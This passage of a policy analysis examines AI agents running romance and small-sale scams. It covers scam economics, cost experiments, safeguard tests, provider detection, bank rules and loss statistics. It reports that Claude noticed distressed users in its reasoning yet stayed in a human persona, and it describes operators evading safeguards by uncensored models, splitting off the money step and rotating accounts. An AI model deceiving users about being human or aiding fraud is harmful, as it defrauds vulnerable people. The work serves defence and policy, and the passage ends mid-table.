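In Herley's model, the scammer scores each person on what he can observe, such as where they live or work, and pursues everyone above a cutoff. A low cutoff catches more victims but wastes effort on people who will never pay. The best cutoff depends on how rare victims are and on the ratio of cost to gain. Herley focused mostly on rarity, and found that a tenfold drop in the density of victims can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of a thousand.

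The table uses the same model to show what happens when costs fall. It takes one of Herley's example curves, on which the scammer's scores rank a real prospect above a hopeless one 90% of the time, and assumes that one person in a thousand would pay $2,000.

| Per million people | $100 per target | $10 per target |
|---|---|---|
| People the scammer pursues | About 1,100 | About 36,700 |
| Victims who pay | About 100 | About 510 |
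| Profit | About $90,000 | About $650,000 |

A tenfold fall in cost produces only five times as many victims, because the scammer was already pursuing the best prospects. The number of people he bothers rises more than thirtyfold. If victims were more common, say one person in a hundred, the same fall in cost would nearly double their number. So cheap agents should make the most difference to scams that few people fall for.

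Agents might also change what scams look like. A gang that can afford to answer everyone has less reason to tell an absurd story. It can tell a believable one and have the agents sort through the replies.

### The costs that remain

A gang also has to collect the money. Herley points out that thieves can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. He counts a target as viable only if the scammer can get the money out, so a willing victim whose bank blocks the transfer is still a loss.

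If collecting and laundering one victim's payment costs *k*, the condition becomes *p* × (*G* − *k*) > *c*. If *k* is $800, the gang keeps $1,200 of each $2,000, and at $10 per target it needs 0.83% of targets to pay instead of 0.5%. At 20 cents per target, it needs only one payer in 6,000, so the cost of conversation hardly matters. The gang is then limited by how much money its launderers can process and how quickly dating sites and messaging services close its accounts. Cheaper conversation doesn't ease either limit, though Meta suspects that agents could help to move money too.

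Staff savings are also limited. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described, 87% of the staff worked on the early stages that agents could take over. If all staff cost the same, spending 90% less on those workers would cut the total staff bill by 78%. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the remaining specialists presumably cost more.

But a compound has large fixed costs that the formula leaves out. It needs buildings, guards and a supply of trafficked workers, and Gressel and colleagues call this approach expensive and logistically complex. Someone running agents from a flat needs none of that. The bigger effect of agents may therefore be to make scams feasible for small offenders who could never have run a compound, provided they can find someone to launder the money.

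### The price of a conversation

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested GPT-4o voice agents on scams such as taking over a bank account and transferring the money out. The agents succeeded 36% of the time, at an average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam. The bank transfer took 26 actions, and most of its cost came from feeding the text of web pages to the model.

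Prices have since fallen sharply. In the free-furniture experiment, Squire paid $18.12 to run both sides of all 1,200 conversations, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost under half a cent per payment for four of the open-weight models and about 13 cents for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with a delivery fee of $35 or $70. However, these sales typically closed by the third turn, and Squire didn't count the cost of a marketplace account that survives moderation or a way to move the money.

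A romance scam takes thousands of messages, and a model normally has to reread some of the history before each reply. The best guide to what this costs is *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes a system that poses as potential victims and chats with scammers. The system ran on Kimi K2, then among the most expensive open-weight models to query. At its busiest, it read about 90 tokens (fragments of words) for every one it wrote. The model bill for the whole system averaged $72.61 a month, kept down partly by the provider's discount on text the model had already read.

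The prices it paid, $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, allow a rough estimate for a romance scam. Suppose an agent sends 40 short replies a day for three months and rereads 5,000 tokens of summaries and recent messages each time. Over the three months it reads 18 million tokens, which cost $10.80, and writing the replies adds less than 50 cents. The whole scam costs around $11 before discounts, far more than the furniture scam but very little compared with a $2,000 loss. The gang would spend the full amount only on targets who kept talking for three months.

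### What "Cheap Date?" tested

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between the cost of agents and the cost of the human labour they would replace. The study measured the cost of using a model to run a romance scam in a synthetic online world. Very small models couldn't run the scam independently, and safety features stopped frontier models from running it. Moderately sized open-weight models complied and could run the scam, cutting the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres.

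EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a test environment that linked a dating site, a social network and a webmail service. Each of 19 models had ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Human reviewers checked the automated judgements of which tasks the agents had completed. Only 21 of the 190 attempts succeeded, all with open-weight models. Since each model had ten attempts, at least three models must have succeeded.

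The successful runs cost about $0.20 each in model fees, while the average run cost about $0.30. If that average covers all 190 runs, the total divided by the 21 successes is about $2.70 per success. A scammer would spend less, because he would soon stop using models that refuse or get lost.

The experiment's weakness is that its targets were synthetic profiles, which the researchers programmed to comply so that they could watch the agents go through the whole sequence. It therefore measures *c* and provides almost no information about *p*. This matters for any threshold based on the cost of each successful deception, such as the tenfold fall that supporters of a fraud domain could adopt. A 90% saving is a tenfold fall only if agents succeed as often as the people they replace. If they succeed half as often, each success costs a fifth as much as before, and the model does not meet the threshold.

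It is also unclear how well the 90% figure applies to long scams. Suppose a compound spends $1,000 a month on a worker who handles a hundred conversations at once. Each three-month conversation then costs $30 in labour, and an agent costing $11 saves less than two-thirds of that. If discounts for repeated text cut the agent's cost to $2, the saving would be 93%. EconoTimes lists longer interactions, less compliant targets, account bans and teams that mix people with AI as possible next tests, any of which could change the figure considerably.

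A hundred conversations is a realistic workload. For *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Associated Press reporter Kinetz (2026) interviewed a man whom traffickers had taken to a scam centre in Myanmar. Kinetz reports that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on AI models from American companies. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. At $1,000 a month, a worker like this costs two cents per person contacted, so an agent can save little on opening messages. The saving has to come from the long middle stage, and it should be smaller than a comparison with unaided labour suggests, because the human workers already have AI.

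### Why low scores in the Institute's study are hard to interpret

The UK AI Security Institute's fraud evaluation, published in February 2026, seems much more reassuring. Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 evaluations across 14 models and three fraud scenarios. Only 5.6% of the responses contained material rated ready for immediate use or better. The figure was 22.5% for the two "uncensored" models, which had been further trained to remove their safety guardrails. The researchers concluded that current risks from text-generation models were "relatively minimal".

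A model can score low because it refuses to help with a scam or because it can't. On the six-point scale, a refusal or an empty answer scores one and generic information scores two, and 88.5% of responses scored one or two. The scores for individual models suggest that refusals explain many of the low scores. When the requests sounded innocent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted score for usable material, 1.45, though it was one of the newest models in the study. A very small uncensored version of Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, had the highest, 3.26.

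The fixed prompts make the comparison between models fair. But the study probably understates what a persistent offender could get, because they would rephrase failed requests, ask for corrections and build on anything useful. Another model did the marking, and it agreed with human experts somewhat less closely than the experts agreed with one another.

In its summary of its study *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk". That fairly describes the 14 models tested, since scores didn't rise with model size or newer versions. But both uncensored models were small, so the study can't show how much help a highly capable model without guardrails would give.

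The summary also says that the ready-to-use answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. The two uncensored models can't account for that on their own, since they made up about 2 of the 31 model configurations that the study's totals imply. If each configuration ran equally often, they produced about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers, and the other models gave such answers about 4% of the time. Removing the guardrails still made ready-to-use answers roughly five times as common.

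All 14 models are now out of date. They include Claude models from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Grok 3 and 4, several Mistral models and the small Llama. None is from the DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi families, whose models Squire found in November 2026 would run a scam. Mai and colleagues saw very few scores of five or six, explaining that these required autonomous work "beyond current model capabilities". Ten months later, "Cheap Date?" reported open-weight agents carrying a scam across three websites up to the request for money.

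An eight-billion-parameter Llama did best in one study and very small models failed in the other, mostly because the tasks differed. Writing a false dating profile takes little ability, but an agent that runs the scam itself has to move between websites, keep track of what it has done and finish a long sequence of steps. Agent-run fraud therefore appears to need a model more capable than the smallest ones but well below the frontier.

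### How well closed models' safeguards hold

In "Cheap Date?", no closed model got as far as asking for money. The paper used one common setup and didn't try to get around any safeguards, so this result shows that the safeguards stop a fairly naive offender. A developer concerned about a stolen or jailbroken model would want to know what the same models could do without safeguards, which the paper didn't test.

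Squire's experiment also included no attempt to defeat safeguards, and the closed models did much worse. The table shows how often each model, playing the seller, got the simulated buyer to pay in advance.

| Model | Type | Paid, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open-weight | 92 |
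| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 90 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open-weight | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 78 |
| Muse Spark, open version | Open-weight | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 0 |

The buyer paid in 76% of conversations with open-weight models and 40% of those with closed ones, though two of the four closed models got the money most of the time. Squire told the seller to get the fee in advance but never used the word "scam", and selling patio furniture looks innocent. A long romance that ends in a request for a bank transfer is easier to recognise as a scam. The safeguards on closed models may therefore work well against the scams their developers had in mind but poorly against small, ordinary-looking ones.

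Sonnet, GPT and Opus seldom refused, but they usually agreed to payment on delivery when a guarded buyer objected. A test that counted only refusals would rate these three about equally, although buyers paid GPT more than three times as often as they paid Opus.

Qwen, which has only 27 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. Each model also played its own buyer, and a more gullible buyer makes the seller look better, so this doesn't prove that the two are equally persuasive. But a scam this simple evidently doesn't need the newest closed model.

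### If open-weight models are good enough

These results give defenders of narrow frameworks a good argument. If a developer holds back a frontier model because it could run romance scams, a gang can still use a mid-sized open-weight model for perhaps 20 cents per attempt. The developer would lose time and revenue while protecting very few people. In developers' terms, the marginal risk of releasing the model is close to zero.

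Frontier frameworks may also cover the wrong models. A moderately sized model will usually fall well below the computing threshold in California's law. A rule that covered only the most capable models would leave open what Francis and colleagues call "the open-source loophole", however strict its fraud threshold.

Some security professionals think criminals have already switched to locally run models, though the claim below is a vendor's judgement rather than a count of cases. Narang, of the security company Tenable, told IT Brief New Zealand that models such as DeepSeek and Qwen make scammers' work easier, because a locally run model has no usage controls and nobody can cut it off by suspending an account.

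In actual operations, scammers evidently don't always choose the model that is hardest to take away from them. Staff in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied used ChatGPT. The software in Kinetz's investigation ran on American companies' models, some of which may have been open-weight. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (2026) covers a network that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Scammers may just find the commercial products convenient, in which case cutting off their access would cause some disruption before they moved elsewhere.

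Moving is not difficult, though. A gang doesn't need its own hardware, because hosting companies rent out access to open-weight models. Squire and *Victim as a Service* both used models rented this way. The developer of a rented model can't see the conversations, but the hosting company might be able to.

The break-even formula shows a gap in the substitution argument. Once conversation is nearly free, a scammer should care much more about *p* than about *c*. Suppose an open-weight agent gets 0.5% of targets to pay $2,000 and a frontier agent gets 1%. The frontier agent brings in an extra $10 per target, so it is the better choice even if it costs several dollars more per target to run. Safeguards on the frontier model would then protect people by keeping scammers on the less persuasive model.

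So it matters whether frontier models are much better at getting money out of people. So far the gap looks small. Muse Spark scored only slightly higher than the best open-weight model on Meta's test, and Google found no significant improvement from earlier models to Gemini 3 Pro. But neither company tested months of conversation with a sceptical person who might lose his savings, where a more capable model would be most likely to do better.

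The argument is also weaker for a company that publishes its weights, because of risk creep. Each release may add little to the ones before it, but some company's model had to be the first that could run the whole scam, and testing that model before its release could have made a difference.

### Frontier tests as a forecast

A fraud test on a frontier model might show what open-weight models will be able to do some months later, even if it prevented no crime with the frontier model itself. Banks and dating sites could use that time to prepare. A developer could publish the result without delaying the model's release, so testing for this purpose doesn't require settling what counts as severe.

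The warning would come too late for simple scams, since open-weight models can already run them. A forecast would be more useful for abilities that no study has yet demonstrated, such as winning over resistant people across several months, doing the work of the specialists who take the victim's money, or, in Meta's example, managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts.

The test would have to measure what a model can do separately from how often it refuses. Today's refusals are of very little use in predicting the behavior of next year's open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals out of it. The low scores in the Institute's study would have been a misleading forecast of agent-run fraud, partly because so many were refusals and partly because the test never let a model act. To make a forecast, a developer would need to run its agent through a whole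 scam in a closed environment, using a version of the model that rarely refuses.

Such tests can be cheap to run. At $0.30 each, the 190 attempts in "Cheap Date?" would have cost about $57 in model fees. Squire spent about another $15 on automated marking. Most of the cost comes from the skilled work of designing the environment and checking the results, and several developers could share that cost by using the same test.

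How much warning a forecast gives depends on how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models, which may well differ from one ability to another. Squire's results suggest almost no lag for a three-turn sale. Researchers could measure the lag for harder scams by running the same test on each new generation of both kinds of model. If open-weight models caught up within a few weeks, banks would have little time to act on the warning. A lag of nine months or a year would give them a chance to change their payment checks before the scams arrived.

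## Who can detect agent-run fraud, and how soon

Developers who leave fraud out of their frameworks expect to catch scammers after a model's release. The best public test of that expectation is a network of dating apps that ran on Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on abuse the company found on its own service, describes the network.

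### The dating-app network

A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and then to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages, which would have taken about 170 workers each writing 1,000 messages a day.

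The studio made money by charging users to keep talking. Matches and messages used up a quota, which users bought coins to refill, so the studio didn't need to pitch a fake investment or ask for a bank transfer. Anthropic gives no figure for users' losses, which may well have been small in most cases. The scheme still counts as agent-run fraud because agents did most of the talking and the studio charged users who thought they were talking to people.

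About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited as gig workers and paid for each message, call and follow. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude couldn't do, and this helped convince users that the apps were authentic. For each message they received, a weaker AI model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

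In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, managers reserve their most skilled staff for taking the victim's money. The dating studio used software for this step and hired people mainly to show that there were real people on the apps.

### Why no single conversation showed the fraud

The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, where people pay to chat with a character they know is a machine. But the studio lied to its users about this in its advertising, and it charged them for messages through the apps' own software. Anthropic concluded that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any conversation. Someone who read a hundred of these conversations could still have thought the product was harmless.

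Claude did have some clues. The studio had told the personas never to admit that they were automated. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Better training might fix those cases, but it would help less in the great majority of exchanges, where Claude had no sign that anyone was being cheated.

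One possible remedy is to make models admit to being AI whenever someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues told three models to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five such questions, 20 times apiece. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. Those models are old now, but the dating personas also posed as human in 2026. A firm disclosure rule would probably have hurt the studio, since some users became suspicious and its software tracked them. The rule would also disrupt some honest role-play, because a model can't always distinguish a sincere question from a line in a story.

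### Why good laboratory results did not carry over

In "Cheap Date?", no closed model asked for a bank transfer. But the test had one agent run the whole scam, including sending the payment details, which gave the model ample opportunity to recognise it. The dating studio never gave Claude the incriminating step. A test that requires the agent to ask for money can therefore make safeguards look stronger than they are against operations where software or staff handle the money.

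Filters that check messages for harmful content have a similar weakness. Gressel and colleagues tried three of them on 250 artificial romance scams, each lasting seven days and stopping before any request for money. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which tend to be short and threatening, but correctly flagged none of the romance scams. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, always for the wrong reason. In one case, it flagged a joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

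A newer tool might do better, since all three filters are more than a year old and two of them mainly look for abusive language. How much better is unclear, because early messages in a romance scam can be identical to those in a real courtship. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at how a conversation develops, for instance whether sudden intimacy leads to talk of money. That could catch a classic romance scam, but it would have missed the dating network if, as seems likely, the personas had no reason to bring up money.

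Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos, its most capable model lines, in any of the fraud it reported. Testing only those lines for fraud before their release would therefore have missed the models the studio used.

### The base-rate problem

Scams are rare among the conversations on a large AI service, so most of the conversations that even a very good classifier flags will be honest. Suppose a provider hosts a million conversations and 100 of them are scams. A classifier that catches 99% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations would flag 99 scams and 9,999 honest conversations. Only about one flag in 100 would be right.

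If the provider closed every flagged account, most of the customers it punished would be innocent. Reviewers paid to check each flag would spend nearly all their time reading harmless chat. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about one flag in 11 would be right, and at 0.01%, about half would be. But nobody has shown a classifier that comes close to these rates on the friendly early stages of a romance scam.

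The provider can do much better with the same classifier by counting flags for each account. Suppose every account holds 50 conversations, the 100 scams belong to two accounts, and staff review an account only when it has at least five flags. An honest account will average half a flag, and its chance of reaching five is about one in 7,000 if false alarms occur at random.

| | Flag each conversation | Review accounts with five or more flags |
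|---|---|---|
| Scams present | 100 conversations | 2 accounts |
| Scams caught | 99 | 2 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | About 3 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 1% | About 40% |

Staff now have about five accounts to look at, so they have time to read the conversations carefully and check what the customer is selling. Pooling can make a poor classifier useful. If the classifier caught only 20% of scam conversations, a scam account would still collect ten flags on average, and at least five about 98% of the time.

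In practice, however, false alarms aren't random. An honest companion app might set off the same alarm in thousands of conversations, and this count wouldn't distinguish it from the dating studio. Someone would have to look outside the account to tell them apart, perhaps by downloading the app and reading what its users are promised. That takes a few minutes, so it is practical for five accounts but not for 10,000 conversations.

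Scammers also spread their conversations across many accounts. The dating studio got access to Claude through resellers that rotated it between many accounts. A reseller's account can also serve several customers at once. Anthropic found one, while investigating biological research, that was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The provider then has to connect accounts through other evidence, such as shared instructions, payment details or network addresses. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that pooling weak signals across accounts caught simulated cyberattacks about 30% earlier, though the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large. Fraud could be harder to catch this way because scammers' messages look so much like everyone else's.

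### What gave the operators away

Anthropic attributed a set of throwaway organisations to the dating studio, along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which Anthropic often disrupts with its general checks for account abuse, whatever the customer is doing. Anthropic also describes developer documents showing that the apps hid features from app-store reviewers, which is far more incriminating evidence than a flirtatious message. It doesn't explain how it got the documents, but the studio wrote its apps with Claude, so they may have passed through the service.

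OpenAI's investigators have also learned a lot from scammers' use of ChatGPT for office work. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes one user who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. It also describes a Cambodian operation called "Date Bait" that targeted men in Indonesia. The men talked first to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, then to human operators who wrote their messages with ChatGPT. The gang had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, meaning the amount the gang hoped to take in a final payment.

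In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams. Its users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and translated discussions about visas and recruitment. Such activity can look ordinary when each request is viewed alone. OpenAI had already said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

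More automation could remove some of this evidence. A gang that replaces its chat staff with agents has fewer debts to record and fewer orders to translate. It could also do its bookkeeping with a different company's model, or with one it runs itself. But it can't easily avoid producing a large amount of similar traffic on a hosted service, so providers will probably have to depend more on pooling as scams become more automated.

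AI providers sometimes first learn of misuse from outsiders. OpenAI began looking into the July network after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic (2025) learned from an independent researcher about a Telegram bot that helped scammers write romantic messages and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Signs of misuse may therefore appear on a messaging service or in public before the AI provider notices them, even when the provider has the conversations on its own servers.

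Account checks can sometimes work very early. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated system immediately banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending any prompts. But the group used infrastructure that other companies had already reported, so a new scam gang with new accounts would be harder to recognise.

### What platforms, banks and victims can see

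No single organisation sees a whole scam. The table shows what each can usually observe.

| | What they can see | When | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Instructions, conversations and linked accounts | From the first message, on its own service | Advertising, payments and other companies' models |
| App store | The publisher, the app and purchases through the store | Before anyone downloads the app | Features hidden during review, private chats |
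| Social or dating platform | Adverts, profiles and first contact | Before or soon after the victim responds | Anything after the conversation moves elsewhere |
| Bank | The payment and often the receiving account | When the victim pays | The conversation behind the payment |
| Victim | The whole conversation | Throughout | Who or what is writing |

App stores have the best chance to act before anyone is hurt, and the dating studio had planned for this. It hid features during review and varied the apps' code to keep the stores from connecting the versions. It could also hide from reviewers that the apps sent some payments to outside processors. Anthropic passed the details to Apple and Google, which could then look for the same publishers and code in other apps. The stores may have been able to find some of this on their own, but they had no way to know from the app that three-quarters of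 the profiles were Claude.

Social media companies can see the adverts that draw people into scams. The "Date Bait" scam used adverts aimed at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts or fine dining, and OpenAI thinks this targeting did a lot to attract victims. Once a man clicked through to the chatbot and then to Telegram, the company that sold the advert could no longer see what happened to him.

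Outside investigators can follow this public part of a scam as well. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (Le Roux, 2026), a study for the research firm Graphika, traced AI-made dating profiles on social media to 26 dating websites. One of the network's Facebook pages had 243,000 followers. Facebook showed the location of only some of the people who ran the pages, eight in the United States and five in China. The company presumably knows more, including who paid for any adverts. Le Roux could see how the network drew people in but not how many of them paid, which only the website operators could see.

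### Banks and the British payment rules

A bank gets involved late, but it has an advantage over the AI provider because it sees the payment whichever model wrote the messages. It can also combine evidence from all the payments into one account. If fifty strangers start sending money to a student's new account, the bank that holds the account has good reason to freeze it, even if each payment looks ordinary to the bank that sent it.

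Banks can detect some frauds more easily than others. A sudden transfer of someone's savings may trigger a check, but buying coins in a dating app looks like any other purchase. A bank would therefore struggle to notice the dating studio's fraud, which relies on many small purchases, although a card company might see an unusual number of refund requests.

British banks have a financial reason to look for scams because, since October 2024, they have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending a transfer. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. A separate rule covers payments the customer never consented to. Someone who sends money to an AI persona has still been deceived into making the transfer, so the scheme should protect her even though no human wrote the messages.

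The reimbursement rules are less clear when the victim also uses an agent. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small firm whose agent settles routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster tricks the agent into paying the wrong account. The bank can argue that the firm authorised the payment by giving the agent that job. The reimbursement scheme covers attempts to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but the rules don't specify whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

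That gap could affect detection as well as compensation. A bank that doesn't have to cover a loss has less reason to spend money preventing it. Banks also ask customers about suspicious payments, which sometimes makes a victim stop and think. If an agent misled by a fraudster answers those questions instead, the bank may get a confident reply and let the payment through.

### How much victims can check

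Victims see more of the conversation than anyone except the AI provider, but they can't easily test who is on the other end. A live video call used to be a fairly good check, but the dating studio got around it by hiring people to take the calls. Gressel and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious partner to do small tasks, such as counting, that people find easier than models do. Those tasks wouldn't expose an operation that can bring in a real person when needed.

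A scammer can also use a simpler trick and send a recorded video. ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, interviewed women who had questioned whether the men they met on dating platforms were genuine. The men refused to talk live and sent reassuring videos that turned out to be prerecorded. The dating studio's software also used recorded video when no worker was available.

AI can also help potential victims detect scams. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. That ratio is probably too high, because OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and requests to check a message are easier to recognise. Still, OpenAI was seeing millions of these checks a month. *Real-time Chatbot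 Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) presents a more specialised tool that tells users what stage of a romance scam their conversation resembles. Both tools help only people who are suspicious enough to ask.

### Correcting course after release

Developers can make corrections after releasing a model partly because scammers have to repeat their scams, and each new conversation gives someone another chance to notice the fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic have both repeatedly shut down scams on their services. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that in three months the company disrupted networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Anthropic shared what it knew about the dating studio with the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

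Investigations can also improve later tests. Probably no one designing a fraud test in 2025 would have thought to include gig workers who take video calls on behalf of a chatbot, but developers now know to look for this.

Finding one scam, however, doesn't reliably prevent the next. Anthropic described the Telegram bot in August 2025 and said it had been improving its detection tools. Eight months later it found the dating network, which it calls a "cousin" of the bot case. It says the network used no new techniques for misusing models but operated at a much larger scale. The safeguards may still have improved; nobody knows how many similar schemes they stopped.

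How soon the companies act is also hard to tell. Anthropic measured the dating network in April and published its report in September, but did not say when the studio began or when the bans took place. OpenAI's July report dates its bans only to "earlier this year". The argument for later correction is much stronger if detection takes a week than if it takes a year, because a scheme of this size can send more than a million messages a week. Providers could settle much of the dispute by publishing the number of days between an operation's first and last use of a model.

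Underreporting delays detection further. Victims of romance scams often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of disapproval, and KSL quotes an FBI agent, Robert Bohls, urging them not to feel ashamed. Their silence matters less when one organisation receives all the complaints. If 1% of the dating network's 25,000 users had complained to the same organisation, it would have received 250 complaints, enough to attract attention. Spread over 20 apps, those complaints would have come to about a dozen for each. Many users may never have complained because they never found out they had been deceived.

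This also makes official counts hard to interpret. RUSI cites a 370% rise in reports of AI-assisted fraud to Britain's national fraud reporting agency. Part of the rise may come from people learning to recognise AI, and the figure excludes victims who still believe they were talking to a human.

Closing a scammer's accounts doesn't return the money. According to KSL, the FBI can sometimes help victims recover some of it. Reimbursement leaves British bank customers better off, but the bank takes the loss and the scammer keeps the money. Some victims lose more money while trying to recover what was stolen. OpenAI's February report describes "False Witness", a set of accounts that posed as law firms and American officials, offered to recover stolen funds, and charged victims for the service.

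OpenAI also can't tell how much money the scams it stops have taken. It estimated that "Date Bait" was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the gang's messages suggested it was taking in thousands of dollars a day. The July network may have contacted hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands. In both cases OpenAI relied on what the criminals wrote and couldn't verify the amounts. A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards are reducing losses will need data from banks.

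AI providers can't monitor an open-weight model running on a gang's own computer. App stores, dating sites and banks can still act, and the WhatsApp lead shows that a platform can notice a scam before the AI company does. But they would lack the provider's records, which in the dating case tied thousands of personas to one studio.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) presents a way to identify an agent's underlying model and instructions through conversation alone, which could link separate scams to the same network. Someone would first have to find the agents and talk to them, which could be done by decoys like those in *Victim as a Service* or by dating sites that receive complaints. But a link between two scams doesn't give investigators a name or an account to close, so they would still have to trace the scammers through the platforms they use or the money they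 collect.

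## Whether many small losses amount to severe harm

Police forces publish the best-known figures on fraud losses, compiled from victims' reports. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, across just over a million complaints. Whether these losses amount to severe harm depends on the threshold, on whether one adds together the losses of unrelated victims, and on how much of the money scammers could not have taken without AI.

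### What the official figures count

The table shows how much of the reported loss comes from complaints the FBI labels "AI Related". Business email compromise means tricking a company into misdirecting a payment, and it includes most CEO scams.

| 2025 losses reported to the FBI | All complaints | Complaints labelled AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
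| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

A complaint gets the AI label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which can overstate AI's role. Someone who put money into a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program would probably mention AI, even if people wrote every message in the scam. If a scammer used one AI-made photograph in a six-month deception, the whole loss counts as AI-related.

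The label can also miss a great deal, because a victim who chats with an agent for three months without suspecting it is AI will not mention AI. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI. Gressel and colleagues found through interviews that compound staff used ChatGPT every day, which is better evidence that the label misses cases.

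City of London Police, who run Britain's national service Report Fraud, say that reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The number of reports rose by 395% on these figures, though RUSI quotes a 370% rise from the police's full assessment. Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) covers a warning from Britain's financial regulator that may well be based on the same 956 reports.

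Some of the rise may come from better record-keeping, because Report Fraud replaced an older and widely criticised system partway through the year. According to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*, 92% of the account-hacking reports that involved a financial loss came in the second half of the year, and police warned against simple comparisons with the year before. Their warning was about hacked accounts, but a service that collects more detail from victims would presumably record more mentions of AI too.

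Report Fraud recorded £3.2 billion in total fraud losses, so the AI reports account for 0.3% of the money, compared with 4.3% in the United States. This fourteenfold gap probably arises because the American label covers any mention of AI, while the British count includes only reports in which the victim names AI as a factor in the crime. A real difference in scammers' use of AI is unlikely to be that large. At the British share, the FBI's AI total would be about $63 million instead of $893 million.

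Neither count covers only fraud run by agents. The British victims who named AI commonly described fake videos of famous people endorsing an investment, which are advertisements that come before any conversation. The FBI mentions scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations, but it doesn't report their takings separately from those of scammers who cloned a voice or faked a video.

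### How small the losses are

The phrase "many small losses" fits some kinds of fraud much better than others. Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* cites figures from the banking association UK Finance of more than 4 million cases in 2025 and almost £1.3 billion lost, an average of a little over £300 a case.

Reports to the police involve much larger sums. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* lists losses of £879.8 million across 34,673 reports, or about £25,000 per report. Victims lost another £102 million to romance fraud, according to City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*. In the American figures, the average AI-related complaint involves just under $40,000, and 18,589 people whose complaints involved cryptocurrency each lost more than $100,000.

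People are presumably more likely to report large losses to the police, so these averages overstate the typical victim's loss. Still, much of the money in the police figures comes from losses that would seriously damage an ordinary household.

### The thresholds side by side

Four published thresholds put a sum of money next to a number of casualties.

| Threshold | Money | People | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
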